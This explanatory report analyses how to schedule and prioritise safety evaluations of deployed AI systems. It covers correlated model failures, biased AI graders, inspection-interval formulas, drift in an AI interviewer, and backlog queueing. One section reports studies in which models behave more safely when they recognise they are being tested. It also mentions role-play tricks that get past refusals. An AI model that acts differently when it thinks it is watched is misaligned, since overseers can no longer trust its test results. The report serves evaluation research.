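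These results are weaker evidence of shared danger than they appear. They mostly concern wrong exam answers, which rarely hurt anyone. Matching wrong answers are also a poor guide to how often two models are both wrong. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two unrelated models may choose the same one. The layout of a test can also make errors look related. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) compared 24 models and found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern linking their answers was a preference for certain answer letters. This preference came mainly from one small model and stayed with the letter when Ali rotated the options.

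The amount of dependence also varies with the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. Correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 are typical among human forecasters. Averaging three equally accurate forecasters is equivalent to averaging about 1.2 independent ones if the correlation is 0.77, and about 2.1 if it is 0.2. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which measured how far models' responses deviated on 62 tasks, found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. A company therefore can't apply one correlation for a pair of models to every kind of fault.

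### When every model fails at once

Correlations between pairs of systems can't establish how often a larger group fails together. For example, three chatbots might each fail on half of all attacks, with every pair failing together on a quarter, exactly as independence predicts. If the third chatbot fails only when exactly one of the other two does, all three never fail on the same attack. If it instead fails only when both or neither of the others do, all three fail together on a quarter of attacks, even though the pairwise rates are the same.

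Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, makes this point with a model much like the beta factor. Every language model fails on the same set of questions, a share π of the total. On the rest, each model errs independently with probability α. The chance that all m models are wrong is then π + (1 − π) × αᵐ. Adding models shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves π unchanged, so beyond a certain size, a larger group brings almost no improvement.

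Chen then measured how often this happens. On 17 of 330 competition maths problems, or 5.2 percent, all 67 models in the pool, from 21 providers, were wrong. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of AI models predicted 2.1 percent. Its predictions were accurate for pairs but got worse as Chen added more AI models, and for the full pool the real rate was about two and a half times the predicted one. On five of 63 hard programming problems, all 18 models tested failed.

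How often all the models failed together depended on the question format. When 52 models answered 130 graduate-level science questions as multiple choice, at least one model got each question right. Chen removed the options from some of these questions and asked for free answers. Every model was wrong on 10 of the 79 questions that could be fully scored. Five language models graded the free answers, so their shared mistakes could have affected that count. Still, real requests to a chatbot rarely come with answer options, so a multiple-choice safety test may understate how often several systems fail together.

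Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to identify models that fail independently without access to their internals. They collected about 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. For every pair of models, they measured how much a compression program could shorten the two sets of answers by using patterns common to both, after removing the effect of character frequency. They then checked which pairs gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks.

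Pairs of models whose answers shared fewer patterns also shared fewer mistakes. On a scale where zero means chance, agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Similarity in the answers' meaning made almost no difference, with agreement of 0.141 at one extreme and 0.139 at the other. The link with shared patterns was modest, and even the least similar pairs failed together more often than they would by chance. Tieman and Markou haven't yet tested whether choosing dissimilar models makes a combined system more reliable.

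### Safeguards and graders with the same weaknesses

The same arithmetic applies inside a single system. Developers often layer their safeguards, for example by training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering what users type and filtering what the model writes back. Suppose three layers each miss 10 percent of attacks. If the misses are independent, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. If a tenth of each layer's misses come from a weakness that all three share, about one in 93 does. These numbers are illustrative, and a real attacker would succeed more often than either figure, because an attacker who finds the shared weakness will keep using it.

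Safeguards can overlap even when their designers meant them to be different. Goel and colleagues give the example of unlearning, which is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers proposed it as a complement to training a model to refuse, but later work found that it functions much the same way. A trick that gets past the refusals may also bring back the "unlearned" knowledge, and a safety case that counts the two as separate layers will be too optimistic.

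Language models also grade many evaluations, because people can't read thousands of answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models, which weren't shown the correct answers, judge the free-text answers that 39 models gave to 8,707 questions. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, a large model from the Chinese developer Qwen marked a smaller Qwen model as correct 71 percent of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67 percent of the time. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51 percent and the smaller Qwen model 41 percent.

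Kim and colleagues found that judges also overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The overrating was greatest for models from the judge's own company. A developer that clears its backlog by using one of its own models as the grader could therefore pass ten systems in a week and miss the same fault in all of them. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each judge's grades for each model against answers that people have verified.

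### Tests that add little to each other

Running the same test again finds few new faults, because the second run mostly misses what the first one missed. Suppose a test suite covers 60 percent of hidden faults. Adding a second suite that also covers 60 percent, and misses faults independently of the first, raises the total to 84 percent. Rerunning the first suite with the same prompts and the same grader leaves the total close to 60. It may rise a little, since a model can fail on the second try at something it passed on the first.

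Chen's experiments with combined answers suggest how large this effect can be, though they measure accuracy, not safety. When one strong model answered the same questions repeatedly, its errors had a correlation of 0.80 between attempts. Among six different models of similar accuracy, the correlation was 0.42. With three answers each, the mixed group was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the repeated model, and it was more accurate in all 60 ways that Chen divided the data.

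Even answers to different questions in one test run may not be independent evidence. Ali found no detectable link between a model's errors on different questions when it drew its answers independently. A link appeared when every question in a run used the same random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices, or the same worked examples in the prompt. The rule of three assumes independent attempts, so 500 error-free answers from one run with a shared prompt may be weaker evidence than the rule implies. Testers can avoid much of this problem with little effort by varying the seed and the examples.

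The most worrying weakness that tests share is that a model may recognise them. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (*Evaluation Faking*, 2025) gave 17 openly available models 313 forbidden requests, wrapped in a role-play trick that often gets past refusals, and varied what the models could learn about their situation. Mistral's large model responded safely 3 percent of the time with no hints and 78 percent of the time when its instructions described the evaluation in full. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, went from 55 to 100 percent.

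Memory of earlier conversations also affected how models responded. Fan and colleagues gave some models a memory of their five most recent test questions and a prompt to consider whether they were being evaluated. Mistral's model then responded safely 92 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent with the prompt alone. Falsely telling it that no evaluation was taking place lowered the rate only to 72 percent. This is a problem for plans to work through a backlog quickly, because a system that remembers its last few tests will recognize the next one more easily.

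The researchers allow that such behaviour may be a habit learned from training data, with no plan to deceive. Recognising a test also didn't guarantee good behaviour. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, mentioned the evaluation in 80 percent of its answers when told about it, but only 34 percent of the answers were safe. Models with fewer than about 32 billion weights mostly showed little of the effect. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and most rarely recognised the test without hints. Apollo's later trouble with Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that hints have become less necessary.

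Repeated testing gives less assurance if a faulty system can recognise the tests. Suppose a system has a 5 percent chance of a hidden fault, and each test catches a fault 60 percent of the time, independently of the other tests. Ten clean results would lower the chance of a fault to about 0.0006 percent. But if one faulty system in ten would recognise every test and behave well in it, ten clean results would lower the chance only to about 0.5 percent, and a hundred would leave it there. Only a test that the system can't recognise, or other evidence, such as monitoring of real use, could lower it further.

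### When a shared fault is easier to deal with

Dependence can also save a developer a lot of testing. If ten systems are copies of one model and all their faults come from it, one good evaluation covers all ten. When systems are only partly dependent, testing one reveals less about the others, and a fault reveals more than a clean result. In the example with β at 0.1, a clean result for one system lowers the chance of a fault in any other only from 5 percent to 4.5, while a fault raises it to about 14 percent. The developer should therefore check the other nine systems after finding a fault in one, but one clean result isn't enough to clear the rest.

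One repair may also fix every system at once. In the earlier example, ten shared faults took 55 system-days to clear because staff repaired the systems one by one. If a single repair to the model fixes all ten on the first day, the total is 10 system-days, or 0.5 when weighted by probability, slightly less than the 0.6 for independent faults. A single repair works best when the developer runs the model on its own computers. Once other people hold copies of the weights, each of them has to install the repair. A central update can also introduce a new fault into all ten systems on the same day.

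A shared model may also be better than the alternatives. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can cause harm even without an unexpected shock. They describe the usual view as a trade-off in which a more accurate shared algorithm improves decisions in normal conditions but can do much worse after a shock. In the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, however, firms chose the best-fitting applicants when each used one of the newest models, even though those models made more similar decisions than a random selection of models did. Chen found that a majority vote among three models of unequal quality was usually worse than the best of the three alone.

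Using different models can make it less likely that every system is faulty but more likely that at least some are. Suppose the company with ten copies of one model moves four of its systems to a different model that is equally likely to have a fault. If the two models' faults are independent, the chance that all ten systems are faulty drops from 5 percent to 0.25 percent, while the chance that at least some are faulty nearly doubles, to 9.75 percent. Real models' faults are correlated, so the drop would probably be smaller. The company would also have to evaluate two models when it was already behind on evaluating one.

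## How long should the interval between evaluations be?

A company that evaluates a system every week finds hidden faults quickly but pays for 52 evaluations a year. A company that evaluates once a year saves most of that money, but the average fault goes undetected for six months. The best interval depends on the price of an evaluation, the fault rate and the damage a fault does before anyone finds it.

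### The square-root rule

Suppose each evaluation costs c and the company runs one every T months, so it spends c/T a month. Hidden faults arrive at a rate of λ a month, each stays in use for T/2 months on average, and each causes a loss of L a month until an evaluation finds it. The average monthly cost is therefore

c/T + LλT/2

Lengthening the interval shrinks the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when a slightly longer interval would save exactly as much on evaluations as it would add in losses. The saving per extra month is c/T² and the added loss is Lλ/2, and setting them equal gives

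T = √(2c/(λL))

For example, if an evaluation costs $200,000, faults arise at a rate of 0.05 a month, and each month a fault is in use costs $2 million, then 2c is $400,000, λL is $100,000, and the best interval is √(2c/λL) = √4, or two months.

| Months between evaluations | Evaluations, per month | Losses from faults, per month | Total | Cost to a firm that bears a quarter of the losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
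| 1 | $200,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 | $212,500 |
| 2 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $125,000 |
| 4 | $50,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 | $100,000 |
| 8 | $25,000 | $400,000 | $425,000 | $125,000 |

Doubling the interval from two months to four, or halving it to one, raises the total cost by 25 percent. A slip from two months to three adds about 8 percent. A modest delay therefore adds little to the total cost if the original interval was right.

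Moderate errors in λ also have a limited effect on cost, because the best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of λ. A company that underestimates λ by a factor of four will choose an interval twice as long as it should and pay 25 percent more than the minimum. But underestimating λ by a factor of 100 makes the interval ten times too long and raises the cost to about five times the minimum, and estimates of λ for rare catastrophes can easily be that far off.

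The last column shows why the interval that is best for a firm may be too long for everyone else. A firm that bears a quarter of the losses sets L to $500,000 instead of $2 million and chooses an interval of four months. This saves the firm $25,000 a month but raises outsiders' losses by $75,000 a month.

The imaginary chatbot's maker spent $18,000 on each evaluation and lost $100,000 for each month a fault lasted. The chatbot developed two faults in six months, so the rule gives an interval of about one month. Quarterly testing would cost $56,000 a month in evaluations and losses, while monthly testing would cost less than $35,000.

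### Control charts and inspection theory

Factories worked on this problem long before AI developers did. Every few hours, inspectors measure a small sample of products and plot the average on a graph called a control chart. If a point falls outside set limits, someone looks for a cause, such as a worn tool. In 1956 Acheson Duncan showed how to choose the sample size, the interval between samples and the limits that roughly maximize a factory's average net income.

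*Economic Design of X̄ Control Chart Under Measurement Error* reproduces Duncan's cost function, which divides the cost of a sample by the interval between samples, as c/T does here. The function also includes the cost of false alarms, which become more frequent when samples are taken more often. AI evaluations can raise false alarms too. If one evaluation in ten wrongly led a company to suspend a product, at a cost of $600,000, each evaluation would in effect cost $260,000 and the best interval would lengthen from 2 months to 2.3.

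In 1963 Barlow, Hunter and Proschan published a model that is closer to the AI case. It describes a machine whose failure only an inspection can reveal, with one cost for each inspection and another for each unit of time a failure goes unnoticed. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, call this method the most famous in the field but hard to use, because the planner must find the time of the first inspection by trial and error. Keller's simpler approach, in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, treats inspections as so frequent that the planner can choose a smooth rate of inspections per unit of time. Kaio and Osaki refined this approach, and for a constant failure rate their formula is the reciprocal of the square-root rule.

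Their version also covers machines that wear out. In one example, the exact method puts the first inspection after 123 units of time, the second 77 units later and the third 70 units after that. The simplified schedule cost less than half a percent more than the exact one. An AI developer that keeps adding tools and users may also face a rising fault rate. If λ doubles every six months, the best interval shrinks by about 29 percent with each doubling, so a company that starts by evaluating every two months should be evaluating every month after a year.

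Keller's explicit solution assumes that the loss from a failure is proportional to how long it goes unnoticed. That's doubtful for a chatbot. Once attackers share a way past its filters, the failure may do far more damage in its second month than in its first, and the best interval would then be shorter than Keller's solution gives.

### When an evaluation misses faults

Everything so far assumes that each evaluation finds every fault. Kaio and Osaki also worked out the case where an inspection misses an existing failure with some probability. A fault that one evaluation misses remains in the deployed system for at least another full interval, so the company should evaluate more often. If each evaluation misses 40 percent of faults at random, their formula shortens the two-month interval to about 1.3 months.

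If an AI evaluation misses the same 40 percent of faults every time, the formula should include only the detectable faults, which arrive at 0.03 a month, and the best interval grows to about 2.6 months. That is twice the best interval for an evaluation that misses a random 40 percent each time, although both have 60 percent coverage.

A company can find out which case it is in by repeating an evaluation and checking whether the second run reveals faults that the first missed. If it reveals almost no new faults, the money would be better spent on a new kind of test than on a shorter interval.

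### Measuring drift in an AI interviewer

The fault rate suits weaknesses that are either present or absent, but many qualities of an AI system improve or worsen by degrees. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) derived a version of the square-root rule for such qualities and tried to measure its inputs on Zara, an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video for the recruitment firm micro1. Zara was conducting roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week. Most of the faults concerned reliability rather than safety, such as sound and picture falling out of sync, but a late evaluation affects the firm's knowledge of both kinds of fault in the same way.

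From March to August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, usually about two weeks apart. They used a nine-part checklist that included pauses, interruptions and conversation structure. One reviewer scored interviews in every batch. A second joined in late May and scored roughly half of each batch from then on.

On the same batches, the newcomer's overall scores were 0.79 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average) lower than the other reviewer's. This gap was larger than the agent's improvement over the whole period, which Zhang and Esposito put at 0.53 standard deviations. The newcomer was much stricter on questions of degree, such as whether a pause was too long, but reported fewer critical failures. The raw average score hardly changed from month to month because the stricter reviewer arrived as the agent was getting better.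 After adjusting for who did the scoring, Zhang and Esposito found an improvement of about 0.10 standard deviations a month.

If a company compares two evaluations done a few months apart, the difference in results may therefore come from a change of reviewers. Zhang and Esposito recommend keeping at least one reviewer the same across all batches and having two people score part of each batch, so that the company can measure how much their scores differ. They would also treat a new version of an AI grader as a new reviewer.

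Their interval formula assumes that the agent's reliability wanders at random. Each week adds an amount q to the variance of the firm's estimate, which is the square of its standard deviation, and each unit of variance costs the firm κ a week. If a batch of reviews costs c, the best number of weeks between batches is roughly

h = √(2c/(κq))

This is the square-root rule with κq in place of λL. It holds when the batches are large enough that sampling noise is small compared with the drift between batches. Zhang and Esposito couldn't calculate the best interval for micro1 because they didn't know the cost of a batch or the firm's loss from unreliability.

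They could estimate how long a result stays informative, which depends on the drift rate but not on costs. If the firm stopped evaluating the agent and released no updates, its uncertainty would reach 0.20 standard deviations after about five weeks. That is the largest change they had seen around a software update, so from then on the firm could no longer tell whether a change that big had happened.

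That estimate is very imprecise. Fourteen batches are too few to estimate a rate of drift well, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1 week to 21. Most of the unexplained movement came from a single jump of 0.34 standard deviations in late May, when the firm's records showed no update to the live agent. Without that jump, the best estimate of the drift is zero. An agent that stays the same for months and then changes within days would fit these data better than one that drifts a little every week.

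Zhang and Esposito couldn't explain the jump. Somebody may have changed the agent without recording it, or the vendor may have updated its model under the same name. The applicants may also have changed, since the share interviewing for software jobs rose from 17 percent in March to 27 percent in May.

The study also cannot show that evaluating the agent made it better, because the firm evaluated the whole deployment and so had no unevaluated group for comparison. About 63 percent of code changes came within a week of reviewers signing off a batch, compared with the 67 percent expected by chance. But this check could easily miss a real link between findings and code changes. In a simulation where every code change followed a finding, it detected the link only 37 percent of the time.

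Complaints provide some independent evidence that the improvement happened. The ratio of support tickets about interviews to tickets about technical problems fell by about 10 percent a month. The number of interview tickets didn't fall, but it grew more slowly than the number of interviews.

Zhang and Esposito then calculated what share of the fall in tickets the evaluations would need to have caused to justify their cost. Reviewers' pay came to $7,806 a month. The firm received 428 fewer interview tickets in September than it would have at May's ratio of interview tickets to technical ones. If each ticket costs $100 to handle, the programme pays for itself if it caused at least 18 percent of that reduction. The $100 is an assumption, and September was a favourable month to choose.

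### Keeping risk under a ceiling

Under the square-root rule, a company accepts more risk when testing gets more expensive. If the price of an evaluation rises from $200,000 to $800,000, the best interval doubles to four months, and the average chance of a hidden fault rises from about 5 percent to about 10 percent. That may be reasonable for faults that cause billing errors, because the company can refund its customers, but it's hard to defend for faults that could kill people.

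The alternative is to set the acceptable risk first. If the average chance of a hidden fault, λT/2, must not exceed p, the interval can be at most

T = 2p/λ

This formula doesn't include the price of an evaluation or the size of the loss, except through the choice of p. In *Optimum Inspection Policies for a Standby Unit*, Nakagawa (1980) compared the two approaches for emergency generators like those hospitals use. He looked for the interval with the lowest expected cost and the longest interval that keeps the chance of a broken generator during a power cut below a fixed limit.

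His cost calculations show that the harm from a failure can have only a weak effect on the best interval. For a generator that fails about every 2,000 hours, the cheapest policy is to check it every 439 hours if a failure during a power cut costs $150. If the failure costs $350, more than twice as much, the best interval is 330 hours, only about a quarter shorter.

A ceiling can require a much shorter interval than the cost calculation does. At a fault rate of 0.05 a month, a ceiling of 5 percent happens to give the same two months, but a ceiling of 1 percent gives only 12 days. At $200,000 per evaluation, that comes to $500,000 a month. If the chance must stay below 1 percent even on the day before the next evaluation, the interval has to be half as long, or six days.

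A ceiling also makes the interval more sensitive to errors in λ. Under a ceiling, the interval is inversely proportional to λ, so if λ quadruples, the interval falls to a quarter. The square-root rule would only halve the interval and would let the average chance of a fault double. With the earlier upper bound of 0.25 a month from a year of clean evaluations, a 1 percent ceiling would mean evaluating every two and a half days.

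Few thorough evaluations can run that often. The company would then have to change something else, for example by releasing fewer changes so that fewer faults arise, or by restricting the system so that a fault can do less harm. Keller also gave a minimax solution for cases where the failure probability is unknown, which is the schedule with the lowest worst-case expected cost.

For irreversible harm, a ceiling on the interval is better than the square-root rule. The rule needs a monetary value for L, and it treats a small chance of a disaster as equivalent to a steady loss of the same average size, even though a company can recover from the steady loss. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for deciding whether an AI system may stay in use, makes the same distinction. Under its rules, a small expected loss never makes an irreversible harm acceptable, and a system can't have full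 approval while a claim about such a harm is unresolved.

Critics of ceilings can fairly object that p is arbitrary. A company might spend $500,000 a month to get under a 1 percent limit when the same money would prevent more harm elsewhere. It could also choose a p that is easy to meet and call the result safe. But L for a catastrophe is just as hard to justify, and with a ceiling the company at least states the accepted risk openly, so outsiders can dispute it. A company can calculate the interval both ways and use the shorter one.

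### Calendar dates and triggers

A fixed interval between evaluations does not adjust to what happens in the meantime. Experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe did not agree on how often to update risk models, which turn evaluation results into estimates of harm. But they generally agreed that new evidence should trigger updates and that a calendar alone is not enough. Possible triggers included the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, a new evaluation result and the failure of a core assumption. On a fixed schedule, people update too rarely when things are changing fast and waste effort when nothing has changed. This is expert opinion about risk models, but the reasoning applies equally to evaluations.

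Triggering evaluations by updates can cost less than running them on a fixed schedule. In the earlier example, suppose the company's own updates cause 0.04 of the 0.05 faults a month, and unseen drift causes the other 0.01. If the company releases an update every four months and evaluates each one before it goes live, evaluations cost $50,000 a month and undetected drift costs $40,000. The total is $90,000 a month, compared with $200,000 for a fixed two-month schedule. But if the company releases an update every two weeks, evaluating all of them costs about $400,000 a month, so triggers work well only if the company can tell which updates matter.

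Srivastava proposes an Evidence Validity Register for this purpose. Each entry links a safety claim to its evidence and records the exact configuration that testers evaluated, including the model, prompts, tools, permissions and data. It also lists a review date, an optional expiry date and the components the evidence depends on. The consequence of changing a component depends on the size of the change and on how much the evidence relies on that component.

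| How much the evidence depends on the component | Small patch | Minor change | Major change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means the old result can support the current approval until a deadline, but can't justify giving the system more authority. "Invalid" means the claim is unresolved until there is new evidence.

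Adding email to the chatbot would be a major change to a component that is critical to the claim about private files, so the evidence for that claim would become invalid. The claim that the chatbot refuses requests for help with weapons might depend only a little on its tools, so somebody would just review it. The company would run one new evaluation instead of two.

Srivastava describes the table's entries as illustrative defaults, and nobody has tested whether the register improves decisions. The register works only if staff list the right dependencies. If an entry lists none, any change larger than a patch makes a retest due. This discourages staff from leaving the field blank but doesn't help when they fill it in wrongly. The rules also apply to each change separately, so fifty patches could turn a chatbot into a very different one without making a retest due. Srivastava therefore suggests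 that each company set its own limit on cumulative change.

Zara's record is good evidence for evaluating on a calendar as well as after updates. The estimated drift was about the same whether or not Zhang and Esposito left out the changes around recorded software updates, and a company that evaluated only after its own updates would have missed the jump in late May. Zhang and Esposito therefore suggest evaluating after every update and basing the calendar interval on the drift not explained by changes in the company's records. In the example above, that is a fault rate of 0.01 a month, and the square-root rule gives an interval of about four and a half months.

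### Findings that nobody acts on

The square-root rule assumes that the company repairs a fault on the day an evaluation finds it. If repairs take a month instead, every fault stays in use for an extra month, which adds λL to the monthly cost, or $100,000 in the two-month example. The best interval is still two months, because the repair delay is the same however often the company evaluates. The company could profitably spend up to $100,000 a month to eliminate the delay.

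Zhang and Esposito prove within their model that if a firm has no capacity for repairs, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, an evaluation does not change the expected loss, whatever it finds. The firm is then worse off by the price of the evaluation. "Repair" has to cover any response here, including restricting a feature, delaying a release or withdrawing the system. If a developer will launch whatever the results show, testing beforehand does not improve the launch decision.

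An evaluation can be worth more to a firm that can make only some repairs than to one that can make them all. In one of Zhang and Esposito's examples, one of two possible faults causes a loss of 10, and repairing either costs 1. Without an evaluation, a firm that can make both repairs does so and gains 8. If an evaluation identifies the real fault, the firm makes only that repair and gains 9, so the evaluation is worth 1. A firm that can make only one repair gains 4 on average by guessing and 9 with the evaluation, so the evaluation is worth 5. They conclude that a budget for evaluations can't be judged separately from the budget for repairs.

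micro1 had new findings about every two weeks but changed the live agent's behaviour only three times in five months. Critical failures rose for several weeks after the April update before they fell. Zhang and Esposito interpret this as a delay in acting on a finding, though a policy of bundling changes into a few releases would produce the same pattern.

The evaluations may have been more useful before release than after. Reviewers' average rating of a test version fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 3.9 between May and June, and the faults behind the drop never reached applicants. The decline showed up in the reviewers' overall impressions but hardly at all in the nine-part checklist, and the records don't show whether engineers acted on those impressions.

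The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler, November 2026) looks more broadly at whether companies act on outside evaluations. It covers 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings about the most advanced AI models, 179 of which met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86 percent), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented in public.

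A company was counted as responding only if it described a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Companies often have reasons to fix a weakness quietly, and those fixes would not be counted, so the 14 percent is probably a lower limit on how often companies act.

Governments could also make a finding useful by acting on it. The Belfer Center researchers looked for policy responses to a wider set of 211 adverse findings and documented them for 40, with only one involving binding action.

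These counts don't show that most outside evaluations are worthless. A developer may fix known weaknesses before an evaluator arrives because it expects the results to become public, and a count of responses to findings would miss those fixes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an exit clause in an evaluator's contract can let a developer keep adverse findings from the public, so that readers learn only that a review took place. The 449 published reports exclude any findings suppressed this way, and nobody knows how often companies acted on those findings.

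If the repair rate really were 14 percent, evaluations would shorten the life of only 14 percent of faults, and the square-root rule would lengthen the best interval for the illustrative company from two months to more than five. A company could then cite its own failure to fix faults as a reason to test less. That would be a mistake, because it treats the repair rate as fixed when the company can raise it.

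Fixes need evaluating too, since they can fail or introduce new faults. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told Huo that testing before a release is a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a similar cycle for outside reviews. A company would document its corrections, and the verifier would then do proportionate retesting, including checks for related faults the corrections might have caused.

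Each fault that an evaluation finds therefore adds another evaluation to the backlog. In the two-month example, with 0.05 faults a month, even a full $200,000 retest after every repair would add only $10,000 a month to the $200,000 that the company already loses or spends.

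## Which evaluations should come first when there is too little capacity?

The square-root rule gives each system its own interval, whether or not a company has enough testers to meet every interval. Suppose five evaluations fall due each month and the team can finish four. The backlog grows by one a month, so twelve evaluations are waiting after a year. A new one then waits three months while the team works through the twelve ahead of it.

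Hiring enough testers to finish five evaluations a month would stop the backlog from growing but leave it at twelve, and each new evaluation would still wait more than two months. With capacity for six a month, the team would clear the backlog in a year. These numbers are illustrative, as are the costs and durations in the examples that follow.

### Delays below full capacity

A team that can keep up on average will still have long delays, because evaluations don't fall due at regular times and some take much longer than others. In the simplest model of a queue, one team works on one evaluation at a time, new ones arrive at random, and their durations also vary at random. If the team can finish m evaluations a month and a of them arrive, the mean time from arrival to completion is 1/(m − a) months. With capacity for four a month, the model gives these results:

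| Evaluations due per month | Share of capacity in use | Mean time to completion | Average number unfinished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 0.5 months | 1 |
| 3.2 | 80% | 1.25 months | 4 |
| 3.8 | 95% | 5 months | 19 |

Testing takes about a week on average, so at 3.8 arrivals a month nearly all of the five-month delay is waiting. Raising arrivals from 3.2 to 3.8 a month adds 19 percent to the work and makes the delay four times as long. At 3.2 arrivals a month, testers are idle for a fifth of the time. That spare time keeps the average delay to about five weeks, so cutting the team would make the delay longer.

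Part of the delay arises because some evaluations take longer than others. If every evaluation took exactly a week, the average wait at 3.8 arrivals a month would be halved, to about 2.4 months. Waits also grow when evaluations arrive in bunches. AI evaluations arrive this way because one new model can make several due on the same day.

Retests count as arrivals too. If one evaluation in five leads to a repair that needs a retest, and one retest in five leads to another, 3.2 new evaluations a month become 4 in total. That uses all of the team's capacity, and in this model the backlog then grows without limit.

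### Three ordering rules

First come, first served is the simplest way to order a backlog. It needs no estimates of risk, so nobody can jump ahead by exaggerating one. But it also ignores real differences in risk, so an overdue test of the chatbot's email tool gets no priority over an overdue test of a spelling checker.

A company could instead evaluate the riskiest system first. AISI weighs similar factors when it chooses research areas, such as whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security. In the simple queue, a rule that ignores how long each evaluation takes can't change the average wait, but putting the riskiest first means that riskier systems wait less and safer ones wait longer.

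Ranking by risk alone can still be a mistake because it ignores how long each evaluation takes. Suppose evaluation A takes three weeks and evaluation B takes one, and each week without a result costs $6,000 in expected harm for A and $4,000 for B. Whichever goes second finishes after four weeks. Doing A first costs $18,000 for A and $16,000 for B, a total of $34,000. Doing B first costs $4,000 for B and $24,000 for A, a total of $28,000. The second total is lower because doing B first delays A by only one week, while doing A first delays B by three.

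A better rule is to divide each evaluation's weekly cost of waiting by the weeks of work it needs and start with the highest result. B scores $4,000 and A scores $2,000. Schedulers have known since 1956 that this order gives the lowest total cost for a fixed list of jobs. In a survey of job scheduling, Jacko (2010) describes the equivalent rule as optimal when a worker can interrupt one job to start another.

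The three rules can give quite different results. Suppose a company has these four overdue evaluations, listed by due date:

| Evaluation | Harm prevented per week once finished | Weeks of work | Harm prevented per week of work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office assistant | $2,000 | 2 | $1,000 |
| Chatbot's email tool | $12,000 | 3 | $4,000 |
| Image generator | $8,000 | 1 | $8,000 |
| Coding agent | $15,000 | 6 | $2,500 |

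Evaluating the systems first come, first served results in $292,000 of total harm while they wait. Evaluating the highest-risk system first results in $302,000, because all the others must wait six weeks for the coding agent. Ranking by the last column results in $230,000.

The second column should count only the harm that the evaluation would prevent. Suppose the coding agent causes $30,000 of expected harm a week. If the evaluation would find the faults behind 60 percent of that harm, and the company would fix five in six of those faults, the figure is $15,000 a week. A saturated test prevents almost nothing, however dangerous the system, so designing a better test should go on the list as a separate job with its own duration.

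Ranking evaluations by harm prevented per week of work tends to favour short ones. If the team always completes one fewer evaluation each month than it needs to, some are never run, and these may include the long uplift trials that developers use to test for the most severe harms. The company could raise an evaluation's priority as it waits, or reserve some testers for long projects. Where a ceiling on risk sets firm deadlines, testers can take those evaluations in order of deadline and use the ranking for the rest. Deadline order keeps the longest overrun as short as possible.

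No ordering rule makes up for a permanent shortage. When a team finishes four of every five evaluations, the rule only determines which one the team leaves undone. If the company knows that it will never evaluate a system, it can restrict or withdraw that system.

### Shared faults and uncertain estimates

Scoring evaluations one at a time assumes that each reveals something about only one system. Suppose three chatbots run on the same model and all their faults come from it. Testing any one of them takes a week and would prevent $4,000 of harm a week in that chatbot. Testing a fourth, unrelated system also takes a week and would prevent $10,000 of harm a week. Scoring each test separately would put the fourth system first, but testing one chatbot could prevent $12,000 of harm a week because all three share the same faults.

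One test covers all three chatbots, so it is worth $12,000 a week and should go first, for a total cost of $32,000. Ranking the systems by their individual scores would put the unrelated system first and then the chatbots one after another, for a total of $46,000.

Evaluation results can also change the order. When systems share some of their faults, finding a fault in one is a reason to evaluate the others sooner.

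The estimates may be very uncertain. In the two-item example, suppose the $6,000 a week for A is the average of a 90 percent chance that A is harmless and a 10 percent chance that it causes $60,000 of harm a week. Based on that average, B still goes first, and the expected total harm is $28,000. If the company knew whether A was dangerous, it would start with A only when it was, and the expected total would fall to $23,200.

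A quick check that settled the question would therefore be worth $4,800. But it would delay both evaluations, which would cost $10,000 a week, so the company should do the check if it takes less than about three days. Nine times out of ten, the check would also save three weeks of unnecessary work.

### Systems that change while they wait

The calculations so far keep each system's risk constant while it waits, but systems continue to gain tools, users and faults. Mathematicians call scheduling problems like this, where things change while they wait, "restless bandit" problems. In the original bandit problem, a gambler must decide which of several slot machines ("bandits") to play next, and each machine stays the same while nobody plays it. In that case, the best strategy is to give each machine a score based on that machine alone and always play the one with the highest score.

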